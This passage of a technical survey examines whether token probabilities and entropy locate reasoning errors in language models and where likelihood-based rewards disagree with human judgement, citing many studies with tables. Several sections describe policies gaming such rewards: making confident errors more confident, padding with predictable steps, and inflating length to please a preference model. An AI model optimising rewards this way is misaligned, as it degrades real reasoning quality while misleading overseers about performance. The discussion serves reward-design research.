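One test is to flag the most uncertain 10% or 20% of the steps and check whether the first wrong step is among them. Here, flagging 10% selects only step 4 and misses the error. Flagging 20% adds step 6, which is the first wrong step. Over many solutions, flagging steps at random would catch about 10% or 20% of the first errors, respectively.

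Another measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we leave out the steps after the error, step 6 has higher entropy than four of the five correct steps, so the AUC for this solution is 0.8.

### Entropy changes at single steps

*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the change in entropy from one step to the next reveals errors. A good step should make the model more certain, so a rise in entropy could signal an error. In the example, entropy rises by 0.28 at the wrong step, but by 0.30 at step 4, which is correct.

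Five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters scored about 2,500 solutions from the four parts of ProcessBench. The models had not written these solutions, and people had labeled the errors. The entropy change was practically useless for telling a first wrong step from a correct one, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53. The average change at first wrong steps differed from the average at correct steps by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

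This is good evidence against using the change in entropy to find wrong steps, but not against every score based on token probabilities. Subtracting one noisy number from another adds noise, and if entropy varied independently between neighbouring steps, the change would have twice the variance of the entropy. Entropy also does not depend on which token the solution contains. A fairer test of likelihood would include the log-probability of the written tokens and score text the model wrote itself, as a confidence reward does.

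### How often the first error is among the most uncertain steps

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*. In one of their examples, a puzzle about football positions, Alice plays right midfielder and trades places with Claire. The model then wrongly writes that Claire is now "left midfielder", giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct "right" 0.222. A few sentences later, it begins a harmless sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Judged by token probability, "At" is therefore much more suspicious than the incorrect "left".

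Wen and colleagues therefore looked for tokens whose probability is unstable. They slightly changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the preceding tokens inside the model, and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. In the random version, they added noise 20 times and computed the variance. In the adversarial version, they made one small change designed to lower the probability of the whole response and recorded how far each token's log-probability fell. With random noise, the probability of "left" fell to 0.696 in one case, while that of "At" barely changed.

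*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the model's weights. It adds random noise to the attention layers to get several slightly different models, then computes three quantities for each token. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged distribution, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. If two models both give two tokens probabilities of 0.5, the total is 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0, as expected for a choice between synonyms. If one model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the total is still 0.69, but the epistemic part is 0.37 because the models disagree.

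The table shows how often the first wrong step was among the most uncertain steps. Each step is a sentence, and its uncertainty is either the "highest" or the "average" uncertainty of its tokens. The results for mathematics (MATH) and logic puzzles are averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with 300 flawed responses for each model and dataset. The results for GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, are averages over two newer models with 20 and 27 billion parameters, with 100 responses each.

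| Score | MATH, top 10% | MATH, top 20% | Logic, top 10% | Logic, top 20% | GPQA, top 10% | GPQA, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging (approximate) | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Negative log-probability, average | 14% | 25% | 16% | 35% | 13% | 30% |
| Entropy, average | 13% | 27% | 17% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Negative log-probability, highest | 19% | 32% | 21% | 41% | 22% | 34% |
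| Entropy, highest | 19% | 33% | 19% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| TokUR, highest | 27% | 46% | 27% | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| Random perturbation, highest | 35% | 51% | 33% | 50% | 28% | 45% |
| Adversarial perturbation, highest | 38% | 54% | 39% | 55% | 34% | 47% |

Ordinary token probabilities carry a little information about where the error is. When sentences are ranked by their highest token score, the top 10% miss about four errors in five. Averaging over the tokens in each sentence brings the result close to chance. For Mistral on MATH, the average log-probability caught exactly 10% of errors, the same as picking sentences at random. Most confidence rewards average over the whole response, which weakens the signal further.

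The better scores come from perturbing the model, which none of the rewards discussed so far involve. Even the best of these scores misses more than 60% of first errors at the 10% level.

The models wrote all the responses themselves. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each, and people who checked 180 responses agreed with 93.9% of its labels. Every response contained an error, so the test shows whether a score can locate a known mistake, but not how often it would wrongly flag a step in a solution without errors.

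Another limitation may make token probabilities look slightly worse than they would be in training. Wen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which nearly always yields the most probable token, so errors caused by drawing an improbable token were rare. Reinforcement learning usually samples at a higher temperature, so such errors would be more common and easier to spot.

Uncertainty also marks correct steps that the model could easily have got wrong. Wen and colleagues took responses without errors and had the models rewrite flagged sentences ten times each. Among the 10% with the least probable tokens, the riskiest sentence went wrong in 10% to 22% of the rewrites, depending on the model and dataset. With adversarial perturbation, the range was 19% to 31%. This helps in deciding which steps to check, but a reward that penalised uncertainty would also penalise a correct solution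 for containing a difficult step.

### Calibration along the chain

Token confidence might also become less reliable as a solution goes on. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures this for Qwen2.5-7B's own solutions to 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao converted the average log-probability of each step's tokens into a confidence between 0 and 1, then compared that confidence with whether the final answer was right.

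The expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its accuracy, where solutions are grouped by confidence and larger groups count for more. The error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula Zhao used cannot give a confidence above 0.818, and all 300 solutions had confidences between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step. When every solution has nearly the same confidence, the calibration error is roughly that confidence minus the overall accuracy, or 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18. Only solutions with at least eight steps contribute to the last figure, and these probably come from harder problems. If the model got 50% of them right, the error would be 0.31 even if its confidence had not changed.

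The trend is also uncertain. Zhao describes calibration error as rising continuously over all eight steps, but reports a rank correlation of only 0.27 between step number and calibration error (p = 0.45), whereas a continuous rise would give a correlation of 1. The labels come from an automatic check of the final answer, so the experiment cannot show whether confidence in a step matches whether that step is correct.

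### Entropy around the first error

The best evidence that reasoning errors show up in token probabilities comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They studied solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had written for competition problems. They split each solution at its blank lines, Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. Average entropy rose sharply at the segments where the reasoning first went wrong. Invalid segments also had higher mean entropy overall than valid ones (p < 0.001).

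In more than 20% of the failed solutions, restarting from the last valid segment led to a correct answer at least once. Some errors are therefore close choices between a good and a bad continuation, and entropy should be high there.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Wei and colleagues found almost no signal. Zhu and colleagues scored the model's own text, measured the level of entropy as well as its local rise, and studied one small model that writes long chains of thought. They also counted a segment as invalid only if its error prevented the model from reaching the correct answer. This excludes wrong steps in flawed positives, so their result does not cover the errors that a check of the final answer would miss.

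Position may be a confounder. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the solution. If errors were spread evenly within that stretch, flagging the first 10% of every solution would catch about 28% of them without using any probabilities. In Wen and colleagues' test on MATH, the highest-token versions of log-probability and entropy each caught only 19%. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it shows that chance is an easy baseline to beat and that position should be a baseline too.

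### Why a significant difference can miss most errors

The same data can give a p-value below 0.001 and an AUC close to 0.5. The p-value depends on the number of steps as well as the size of the difference between correct and wrong steps, while the AUC depends only on how much the two groups overlap.

Suppose a researcher has scores for 5,000 wrong and 5,000 correct steps. Both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the averages differ by 0.12 standard deviations, the largest difference that Wei and colleagues found. The test statistic is then

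0.12 × √(5,000 / 2) = 6

which corresponds to a p-value of about 2 in a billion. But the AUC is

Φ(0.12 / √2) ≈ 0.53

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A threshold that flags 10% of the correct steps would flag only 12% of the wrong ones. If one step in 20 is wrong, about 6% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 5% of steps picked at random. Collecting more data would make the p-value even smaller and leave these percentages unchanged.

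An average difference can still affect training because the policy learns from many thousands of responses. However, the training signal against wrong steps would be very weak compared with the effect of everything else that changes the score, such as wording and length. Zhu and colleagues' averages may well reflect a larger difference than 0.12, but a p-value alone doesn't give its size.

### Judging whole solutions

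Token probabilities are better for detecting a wrong final answer than for finding the wrong step. Zhang, Shi and colleagues compared several scores on Llama 3.1 8B's own solutions, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was correct. DeepScaleR is the hardest of the three datasets. The table gives each score's AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers.

| Score for the whole response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | DeepScaleR |
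|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Self-certainty | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TokUR, aleatoric uncertainty | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TokUR, epistemic uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Self-certainty locates wrong steps fairly well, which helps explain why it can work as a reward for a while. Log-likelihood is close to chance on the two harder sets.

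TokUR's lead may come less from perturbing the weights than from how it combines tokens. Its aleatoric score averages ordinary entropies from slightly altered models, yet it does as well as the other two TokUR scores. All three add up the uncertainty of every token, so longer responses tend to score higher. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong solutions are often longer, so part of the signal could be length. TokUR also scores whole responses better than it locates errors. It caught only about 27% of first wrong steps in the top 10%, although the response and step figures come from different models and settings.

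Wei and colleagues found that, averaged over many ProcessBench solutions, entropy fell further over the course of correct solutions than incorrect ones and ended at a lower level. This held for all five models and all four datasets, although the decline was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on MATH and Omni-MATH.

They turned this pattern into a reward. For each step, they take the highest entropy from that step to the end. The quality score is 1 minus the average of these values divided by log 20. Step entropies of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same four values, which average 0.3, so the score is 0.90. If the order is 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 instead, the values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.4, so the score falls to 0.87. A late rise in entropy therefore lowers the score more than an early one.

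The method multiplies this score by a factor that favours shorter responses, and gives a reward of 0 if the final answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues report that it balances accuracy and length better than competing methods. However, a flawed positive whose entropy falls smoothly would also get a high reward.

Zhao found a similar pattern with a different kind of entropy. After each step, the model completes the solution five times, and the entropy measures how much the five final answers vary. In the 300 GSM8K solutions, accuracy was 68.8% when entropy never increased from one step to the next, and 46.8% when it did. The gap was larger on MATH-500, at 63.7% against 30.4%. The total drop in entropy did not predict accuracy. This kind of entropy can't be calculated from the token probabilities of a single response because it requires generating extra completions.

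### Hesitant and confident errors

A score based on uncertainty can detect an error only if the model spread its probability over several continuations where the error occurred. It misses confident errors, where the model put nearly all its probability on the wrong continuation. These occur when the model has learned a mistake as a rule, such as cancelling digits in a fraction, or when a wrong step follows from an earlier error.

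Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for both patterns in models' own solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems. They computed the average and peak of five uncertainty measures over opening segments of 128 to 2,048 tokens and over each whole solution. They then trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

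If the opening predicts failure better than the full text does, they call the pattern committed failure. They interpret it as the model settling on a wrong path early, after which its later tokens added only noise. If the full text always predicts best, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty. Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty.

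The evidence for committed failure is weaker than these counts suggest. In most of the 14 cases, the confidence interval for the opening's advantage included zero, and the pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thoria and colleagues also point out that the opening did better in all 14 cases, but this is close to circular because a combination counted as committed only if its opening did better. Picking the best of several opening lengths also made that result more likely.

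Still, if a model gives a wrong path high probability, both token confidence and majority voting would miss the error. On GPQA, agreement among 15 sampled answers predicted failure much better than the uncertainty of one response, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, within the margin of error for each model. All these labels come from automatic checks of the final answer, so the study does not locate the wrong steps.

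Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, looked at individual steps but measured the confidence that models state in words. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and gave two confidence percentages after each step, one for the step itself and one for the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. It had matched the human label on 85 of 100 flawed solutions from ProcessBench, and Theron checked its labels on 30 new solutions and found 28 correct.

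At the first wrong step, the models' average stated confidence in the solution so far was still between 95% and 99.9%. Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so a score that simply falls as the solution goes on can seem to detect errors. Theron therefore compared steps at the same position, and the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence fell by 1.23 points more at wrong steps than at matching correct ones. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but it barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones, with an AUC of only 0.56. The model's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of wrong steps and 4.1% of correct ones.

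The solutions included 231 that reached a correct final answer despite an earlier wrong step. These flawed positives made up between 5% and 16% of each model's solutions with correct final answers, counting only problems the model answered correctly some of the time, and the models produced them while stating high confidence.

Theron also found that changing the stated percentages to 10% instead of 95% just after the first wrong step raised the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The models could evidently respond to low stated confidence, but they rarely stated it in the right place. Low confidence after a correct step did harm, because the models then abandoned good reasoning. Theron calculates that, with ordinary instructions, at least 36% of the steps a detector flags would have to be actual errors for Qwen2.5-7B to benefit, and at least 56% for Llama.

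A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities. For example, it could write "98%" after a step whose tokens had high entropy. Theron leaves the comparison between the two to future work. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that token probabilities would detect such errors somewhat better than chance but still miss most of them.

### When the score becomes the reward

These detection rates come from models that had not been trained to improve the score being tested. Such training can destroy the relationship that made the score useful. In the football example, the model can become more certain by moving probability from "left" to "right", or by moving even more onto "left". A confidence reward would increase in either case. If the probability of "left" rises from 0.77 to 0.99, the entropy at that position falls from about 0.56 to 0.06, and neither entropy nor token probability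 would reveal the error. Jin and colleagues' experiments with self-certainty on programming problems also suggest that training can have this effect.

A score based on the shape of the entropy can also rise without better reasoning. Suppose a model adds four predictable closing steps, each with an entropy of 0.1, to the four-step solution whose quality score was 0.87. The average entropy falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the quality score rises to 0.92. If these steps made the response one standard deviation longer than the group average, the length factor would reduce the score by about 5%, so the padded version would still score slightly higher than the original. Only an experiment could show whether a policy would learn to do this.

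Wei and colleagues reward only responses with a correct final answer, which gives some protection against confident errors. "Left midfielder" leads to a wrong answer, so it gets no reward. But a confident error that happens to lead to the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, can still be rewarded.

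## Where likelihood and human judgement disagree

Whether a likelihood reward matches human judgement depends on what people are judging. Someone checking a proof decides whether the argument is sound, while someone marking an exercise may only decide whether the answer is acceptable. When people compare two stories, they decide which is better, and often no fact can settle the question.

A model's likelihoods can disagree with human judgement in at least three ways. They can be too high for an unsound argument, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64, which makes the correct answer, 1/4, more predictable. They can be too low for an acceptable answer that differs from the reference answer. They can also rank the worse of two texts higher because it is more predictable.

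### One reference, several valid answers

"Name an integer whose square exceeds 50" has infinitely many correct answers, since any integer that is at least 8 or at most −8 qualifies. Suppose the reference answer is 8, and a chain of thought calculates that 9 squared is 81 and ends with 9 as the answer. Any person would judge that chain correct, but the policy will almost certainly write "9" after it, so the probability of "8" is close to zero. The table shows four chains with made-up probabilities and the advantages that GRPO would give them.

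| Chain of thought | A person's verdict | Probability of "8" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that 7² = 49 is too small and settles on 8 | correct | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Concludes that any integer from 8 upwards will do | correct | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Miscalculates 7² as 51 and settles on 7 | wrong | 0.05 | −0.89 |
| Finds that 9² = 81 and settles on 9 | correct | 0.01 | −0.99 |

A real policy might score the chain ending in 9 slightly above the one ending in 7, but training would still make both less probable. A verifier that compares the answer with 8 would also wrongly penalize 9, while a program that checks the answer by squaring it would not. The problem comes from scoring against a single reference, not from using probabilities. A confidence reward uses no reference answer, so it could score 8 and 9 equally if the policy's confidence in both were equal.

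Over many questions that each have several valid answers, a reward based on the likelihood of the reference answer trains the policy to predict which valid answer the dataset contains. If the dataset always gives the smallest one, the policy can learn this convention and loses only some variety. If the dataset's choices follow no pattern, the reward penalises correct chains of thought more or less at random.

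Yu and colleagues regard graded scores as an advantage. They argue that if the reference answer is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1, but a 0-or-1 reward gives both 0. This makes sense if 199 comes from a small slip near the end. However, the probability reward depends on token probabilities, not numerical distance, so a chain that concludes 199 need not make "200" more probable than a chain that concludes 1. When Yu and colleagues added the probability reward to a rule-based one on mathematics data, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA and fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva.

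### One wording among many

The problem is much worse for long answers. Suppose a reference answer explains why leaves change colour in autumn, and at 20 points either of two words would have been equally good. The same explanation then has about a million versions. Even a policy that wrote only these versions, each equally often, would give the reference a probability of about one in a million.

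This penalty does little harm by itself, because every chain for the question shares it and GRPO subtracts the group average. Dividing by the reference's length only changes how much weight each question gets, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note. It doesn't change the ranking of a question's chains, since they share the same reference.

The remaining differences depend on how probable each chain makes the reference. One chain might mention carotenoids, the yellow and orange pigments, and so make that word more probable in the reference. Another might explain that the tree is recovering nutrients from its leaves. Both are good starts, but the first scores higher if the reference mentions pigments and not nutrients. The reward measures resemblance to one good answer, which only partly overlaps with quality.

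### RLPR's test against human labels

Yu and colleagues compared their reward, the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens, with human judgements of correctness. They took questions from DeepScaleR and the multi-subject dataset WebInstruct, and had a published model write eight responses to each question. People marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers kept 50 questions from each dataset, all with at least one correct and one incorrect response. They then calculated the AUC, which is how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one to the same question.

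| Score | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Learned verifier | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Mean token probability | at least 2% above the learned verifier | at least 20% above the learned verifier |

These gains put the probability reward at about 0.94 or more on mathematics, roughly level with the rule. On general questions it reaches at least 0.83 if the 20% gain is relative, or at least 0.89 if it is in percentage points. Even a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters beat the learned verifier on both datasets. These results are good evidence that the reward can distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, particularly where a rule is too strict about wording.

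Yu and colleagues also checked whether the reward simply tracked the length or entropy of the response. The average rank correlation was −0.060 for length and 0.059 for entropy, and only 8% of questions had a statistically significant correlation. With eight responses per question, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, so the 8% figure is weak evidence that the reward doesn't track either one. The averages are better evidence, as they show no consistent preference for long or short responses.

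The test doesn't check the reasoning, because it counts flawed positives as correct. For example, a group might contain four sound responses, two flawed positives and two wrong answers. If the flawed positives score highest, the sound responses next and the wrong answers lowest, the AUC for correctness is 1. But the AUC for soundness is only 0.5, because each sound response scores above the two wrong answers and below the two flawed positives.

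The researchers also dropped questions for which all eight responses were correct, because an AUC for correctness cannot be calculated for them. A likelihood reward still favours some responses to such a question over others, and the test cannot show whether it favours the sound ones.

### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

The closest thing to a direct test of likelihood against human preference comes from research on story generation. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model receives a summary of the story so far, an outline of the whole book, descriptions of three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan, which a second model turns into a chapter.

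The reward measures how much the plan helps the second model to predict the real next chapter:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100%

If the plan lowers perplexity from 10 to 9.8, the improvement is 2%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 below 1%, 0.9 below 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The second model is a fixed copy of the policy from before training, so the policy cannot raise its reward by altering the scorer. Small percentages add up over a long text. For a chapter of 2,500 tokens, an improvement of 1.68%, the average for science fiction after training, raises the log-probability by about 42.

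The data came from 30 novels published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. Four of the novels were for testing. People who worked in creative writing read pairs of generated chapters from these four, along with the story information, and said which they preferred. Each comparison of two methods used 20 pairs, with one judgement per pair. The published percentages for overall preference correspond to these counts:

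| Trained plans compared with | Model size | Preferred trained plans | No preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 7 billion | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Plans from the untrained model | 7 billion | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chapters | 7 billion | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| No plan | 3 billion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Plans from the untrained model | 3 billion | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chapters | 3 billion | 16 | 3 | 1 |

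The comparison with untrained plans matters most, because it separates the effect of the reward from the effect of having a plan. For the larger model, trained plans beat untrained ones 11 to 6, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The 13 to 4 result against no plan is stronger evidence, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The wide margins over supervised fine-tuning are partly due to that method's poor output, which was often repetitive.

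Gurung and Lapata also compared the reward, which was the improvement in likelihood, with the readers' verdicts across 60 pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.33 (p = 0.01). Some of it may come from pooling three comparisons. Trained plans had higher rewards and won more often, which would produce a correlation even if the reward did not predict which of two trained plans readers preferred.

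The readers judged only the chapters, and a plan can become less sensible while its reward rises. One published plan from before training describes a coherent series of scenes and improves the prediction by 1.50%. The plan for the same chapter after training improves it by 2.58%, but ends by repeating that the chapter closes with a "sense of closure" because the whole story is over. Training also made the 7-billion-parameter model copy more. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear in the story information fell from 60.7% to 29.8%. Copied names and events may well help a model predict the real chapter, even if a person would find the plan poor.

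A plan can also raise the likelihood of almost any chapter with generic remarks, such as that the chapter is interesting. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a penalty for raising the likelihood of a random chapter from another book. With equal weights, a generic plan that improves the real chapter by 1.2% and the random one by 1.1% would score 0.1, while a specific plan with improvements of 1.5% and 0.1% would score 1.4. The penalty removes credit for general fluency, but to score well, a plan still has to match the story the novelist happened to write.

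### The likelihood trap

An older problem with rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own text is that people may give lower ratings to text whose likelihood is very high. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages generated by a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a 30-token continuation, the length in their main experiment, that peak corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.14. They called the decline at high likelihood the likelihood trap.

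Their examples show why the relationship reverses. One prompt describes companies changing their phone menus to push customers towards email. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 is nonsense, one with −86 is a reasonable sentence, and one with −23 repeats the prompt, which makes it easy to predict.

Ordinary sampling rarely produces such text. In one test, fewer than 0.5% of samples had log-probabilities above the peak, so likelihood was a fairly good guide to quality over the range in which the model usually wrote. Training with a confidence reward shifts that range by making high-likelihood text more common. The repetitive responses in He and colleagues' experiments with trajectory log-probability look much like this trap. A reference-likelihood reward carries less of this risk because the text it scores is fixed and usually good.

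People also routinely use words that fit the context precisely but rank low in a model's next-token distribution, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out. This can happen even with an accurate model, since several good words may fit the same position and some of them must rank low. A reward for predictability would discourage the model from using those words.

Newer models have gone through training on human preferences, and GPT-2 had not. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, analyse what this training does to the relationship. In theory, the tuned distribution q follows from the original distribution p by the same formula as in majority voting, here written with logarithms:

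log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here r(y) is the score that a reward model gives to text y, β is again the strength of the pull towards the original model, and Z is the rescaling constant. In a large sample of texts from the tuned model, the average of log q settles near a fixed value. The average of log p(y) + r(y)/β must also be nearly constant, so a higher average reward goes with a lower average likelihood under the original model. With β = 0.1, a sample whose average reward is 0.5 higher has an average log-probability about 5 lower. The researchers also observed this trade-off in publicly available tuned models.

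The result is narrower than the likelihood trap. It concerns averages over collections and the original model's probabilities, whereas a confidence reward uses the current policy's probabilities for single responses. It also relies on a reward model instead of human readers. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2020 experiment with human ratings of recent models, so it is unknown whether the peak still exists or where it now lies.

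### Model judges and predictable text

Language models used as judges may also favour predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared model and human judgements on pairs of responses. The models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written them. This could explain why models often prefer their own text, which tends to have low perplexity for them.

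Later studies suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preference between two answers had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in their log-perplexity, so that difference accounts for at most 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones of the same perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with those of other models at similar perplexities. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions.

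Some of the apparent self-preference may also be poor judgement. A judge that cannot solve a hard problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it cannot detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge chooses its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

If a judge favours predictable text even slightly, it will probably overstate the benefit of training that makes text more predictable. Human preferences can differ sharply from a score based on predictability. In early trials by Gurung and Lapata, readers almost always preferred the real next chapter to anything the models wrote, although a model would probably find its own chapter more predictable.

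### When ratings part after training

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, show how far an automatic judge and human readers can disagree after training. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer open-ended questions using four rewards, none of which was a likelihood. ROUGE-L measures the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning. PrefBERT, their own small scoring model, learned from rated answers. The fourth reward came from a larger model trained on preferences between responses.

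GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 of the questions without seeing the models' names. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
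| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Larger preference model's reward | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

The model trained with the larger preference model had the highest GPT-4 rating in the table but the second-lowest human rating. Its reward rose with length, and by step 60 its answers were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. The human raters found the answers too wordy, while GPT-4 seems to have rated them higher for the extra material.

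The human results are less clear than they look from the ratings alone. The annotators had developed PrefBERT, and they could easily recognise a 710-word answer even with the model's name hidden. When they ranked the answers, the wordy model had a slightly higher win rate than the starting model (14.8% against 12.6%), the reverse of the ratings. Still, GPT-4 and the annotators differed widely on the wordy answers, and a similar gap could appear between human judgement and the average log-probability per token, which also rewards padding.

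### How reliable are the people?

A disagreement alone does not show that the reward is wrong. Even the expert graders of the Open Proof Corpus sometimes overlooked errors, and readers with less expertise or time probably miss more, especially in text that reads well. Presentation also affects human ratings. The model trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the starting model, and Li, Chang and colleagues report that annotators often praised the trained model's readability.

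People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers asked to rate the variety of a set of responses gave low ratings to varied sets of poor quality. The researchers had to ask them to rate quality separately first, then tell them to ignore it when rating variety. Similarly, someone asked whether an argument is sound may partly rate how clear it is.

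People often disagree on matters of taste without anyone making a mistake. Gurung and Lapata had three annotators judge the same 20 pairs of chapters and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.21 for overall preference and 0.06 for use of language. If annotators chose each side half the time with no ties, then at a kappa of 0.21 two annotators would agree on about 60% of chapter pairs on average.

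This limits how well any score can match them. Suppose that each pair has a majority view and that every annotator independently gives it with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². A perfect score, which always gives the majority view, agrees with a single annotator with probability a:

| Agreement between two annotators | Highest possible agreement between a score and one annotator |
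|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is higher than the agreement between two annotators because, when a model is compared with an annotator, only the annotator departs randomly from the majority. Collecting several judgements per pair raises the ceiling further. If each annotator matches the underlying view 73% of the time (a = 0.73), the majority of three matches it about 82% of the time.

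Gurung and Lapata's correlation of 0.33 looks better given how little their annotators agreed. With a kappa of 0.21, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with one annotator's verdicts. That figure is rough, since they measured agreement on 20 pairs from the comparison they expected to be hardest, and annotators may have agreed more on the others.

The same calculation helps interpret a result in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), where a storytelling reward model matches the preferences of professional screenwriters on 68% of 500 pairs. The model is close to the ceiling of 72% if two screenwriters agree on 60% of such pairs, but far below the ceiling of 95% if they agree on 90%. Li, Lei and colleagues note that annotators of creative writing tend to agree poorly and that creative writing has no single correct answer. This also makes it less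 plausible to assume, as the calculation does, that there is a majority view from which annotators depart at random.

Limited agreement among people is less of an excuse for a likelihood reward when they judge soundness or correctness, because more careful checking can raise their agreement in a way that it cannot for taste. Anyone who doubts that 9 is an acceptable answer can square it, and a grader who missed an invalid step can usually see it once someone points it out. Without such checking, people and a likelihood reward may both favour text that contains an error, because fluent writing can hide the error from a reader and also be highly predictable to the policy.

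## Experiments that would test the gap

No one seems to have published a study in which experts grade the reasoning steps of a policy trained with a likelihood reward. Four experiments would help fill this gap: inserting errors into sound solutions, selecting the most likely of many responses, training with different rewards, and replacing the model that computes the reward. Researchers have already run similar versions of all four, but never with experts grading the reasoning.

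### Inserting an error into a sound solution

The cheapest experiment needs no training. An expert confirms that a solution is sound, someone changes one step, and the software compares the reward before and after. The problem x² = 5x, which asks for the largest solution, shows the versions needed:

| Version | Chain of thought | Answer | Should the reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x² − 5x = 0, so x(x − 5) = 0, so x is 0 or 5 | 5 | |
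| Harmless rewording | Subtracting 5x and factoring gives x(x − 5) = 0, which holds for 0 and 5 | 5 | No |
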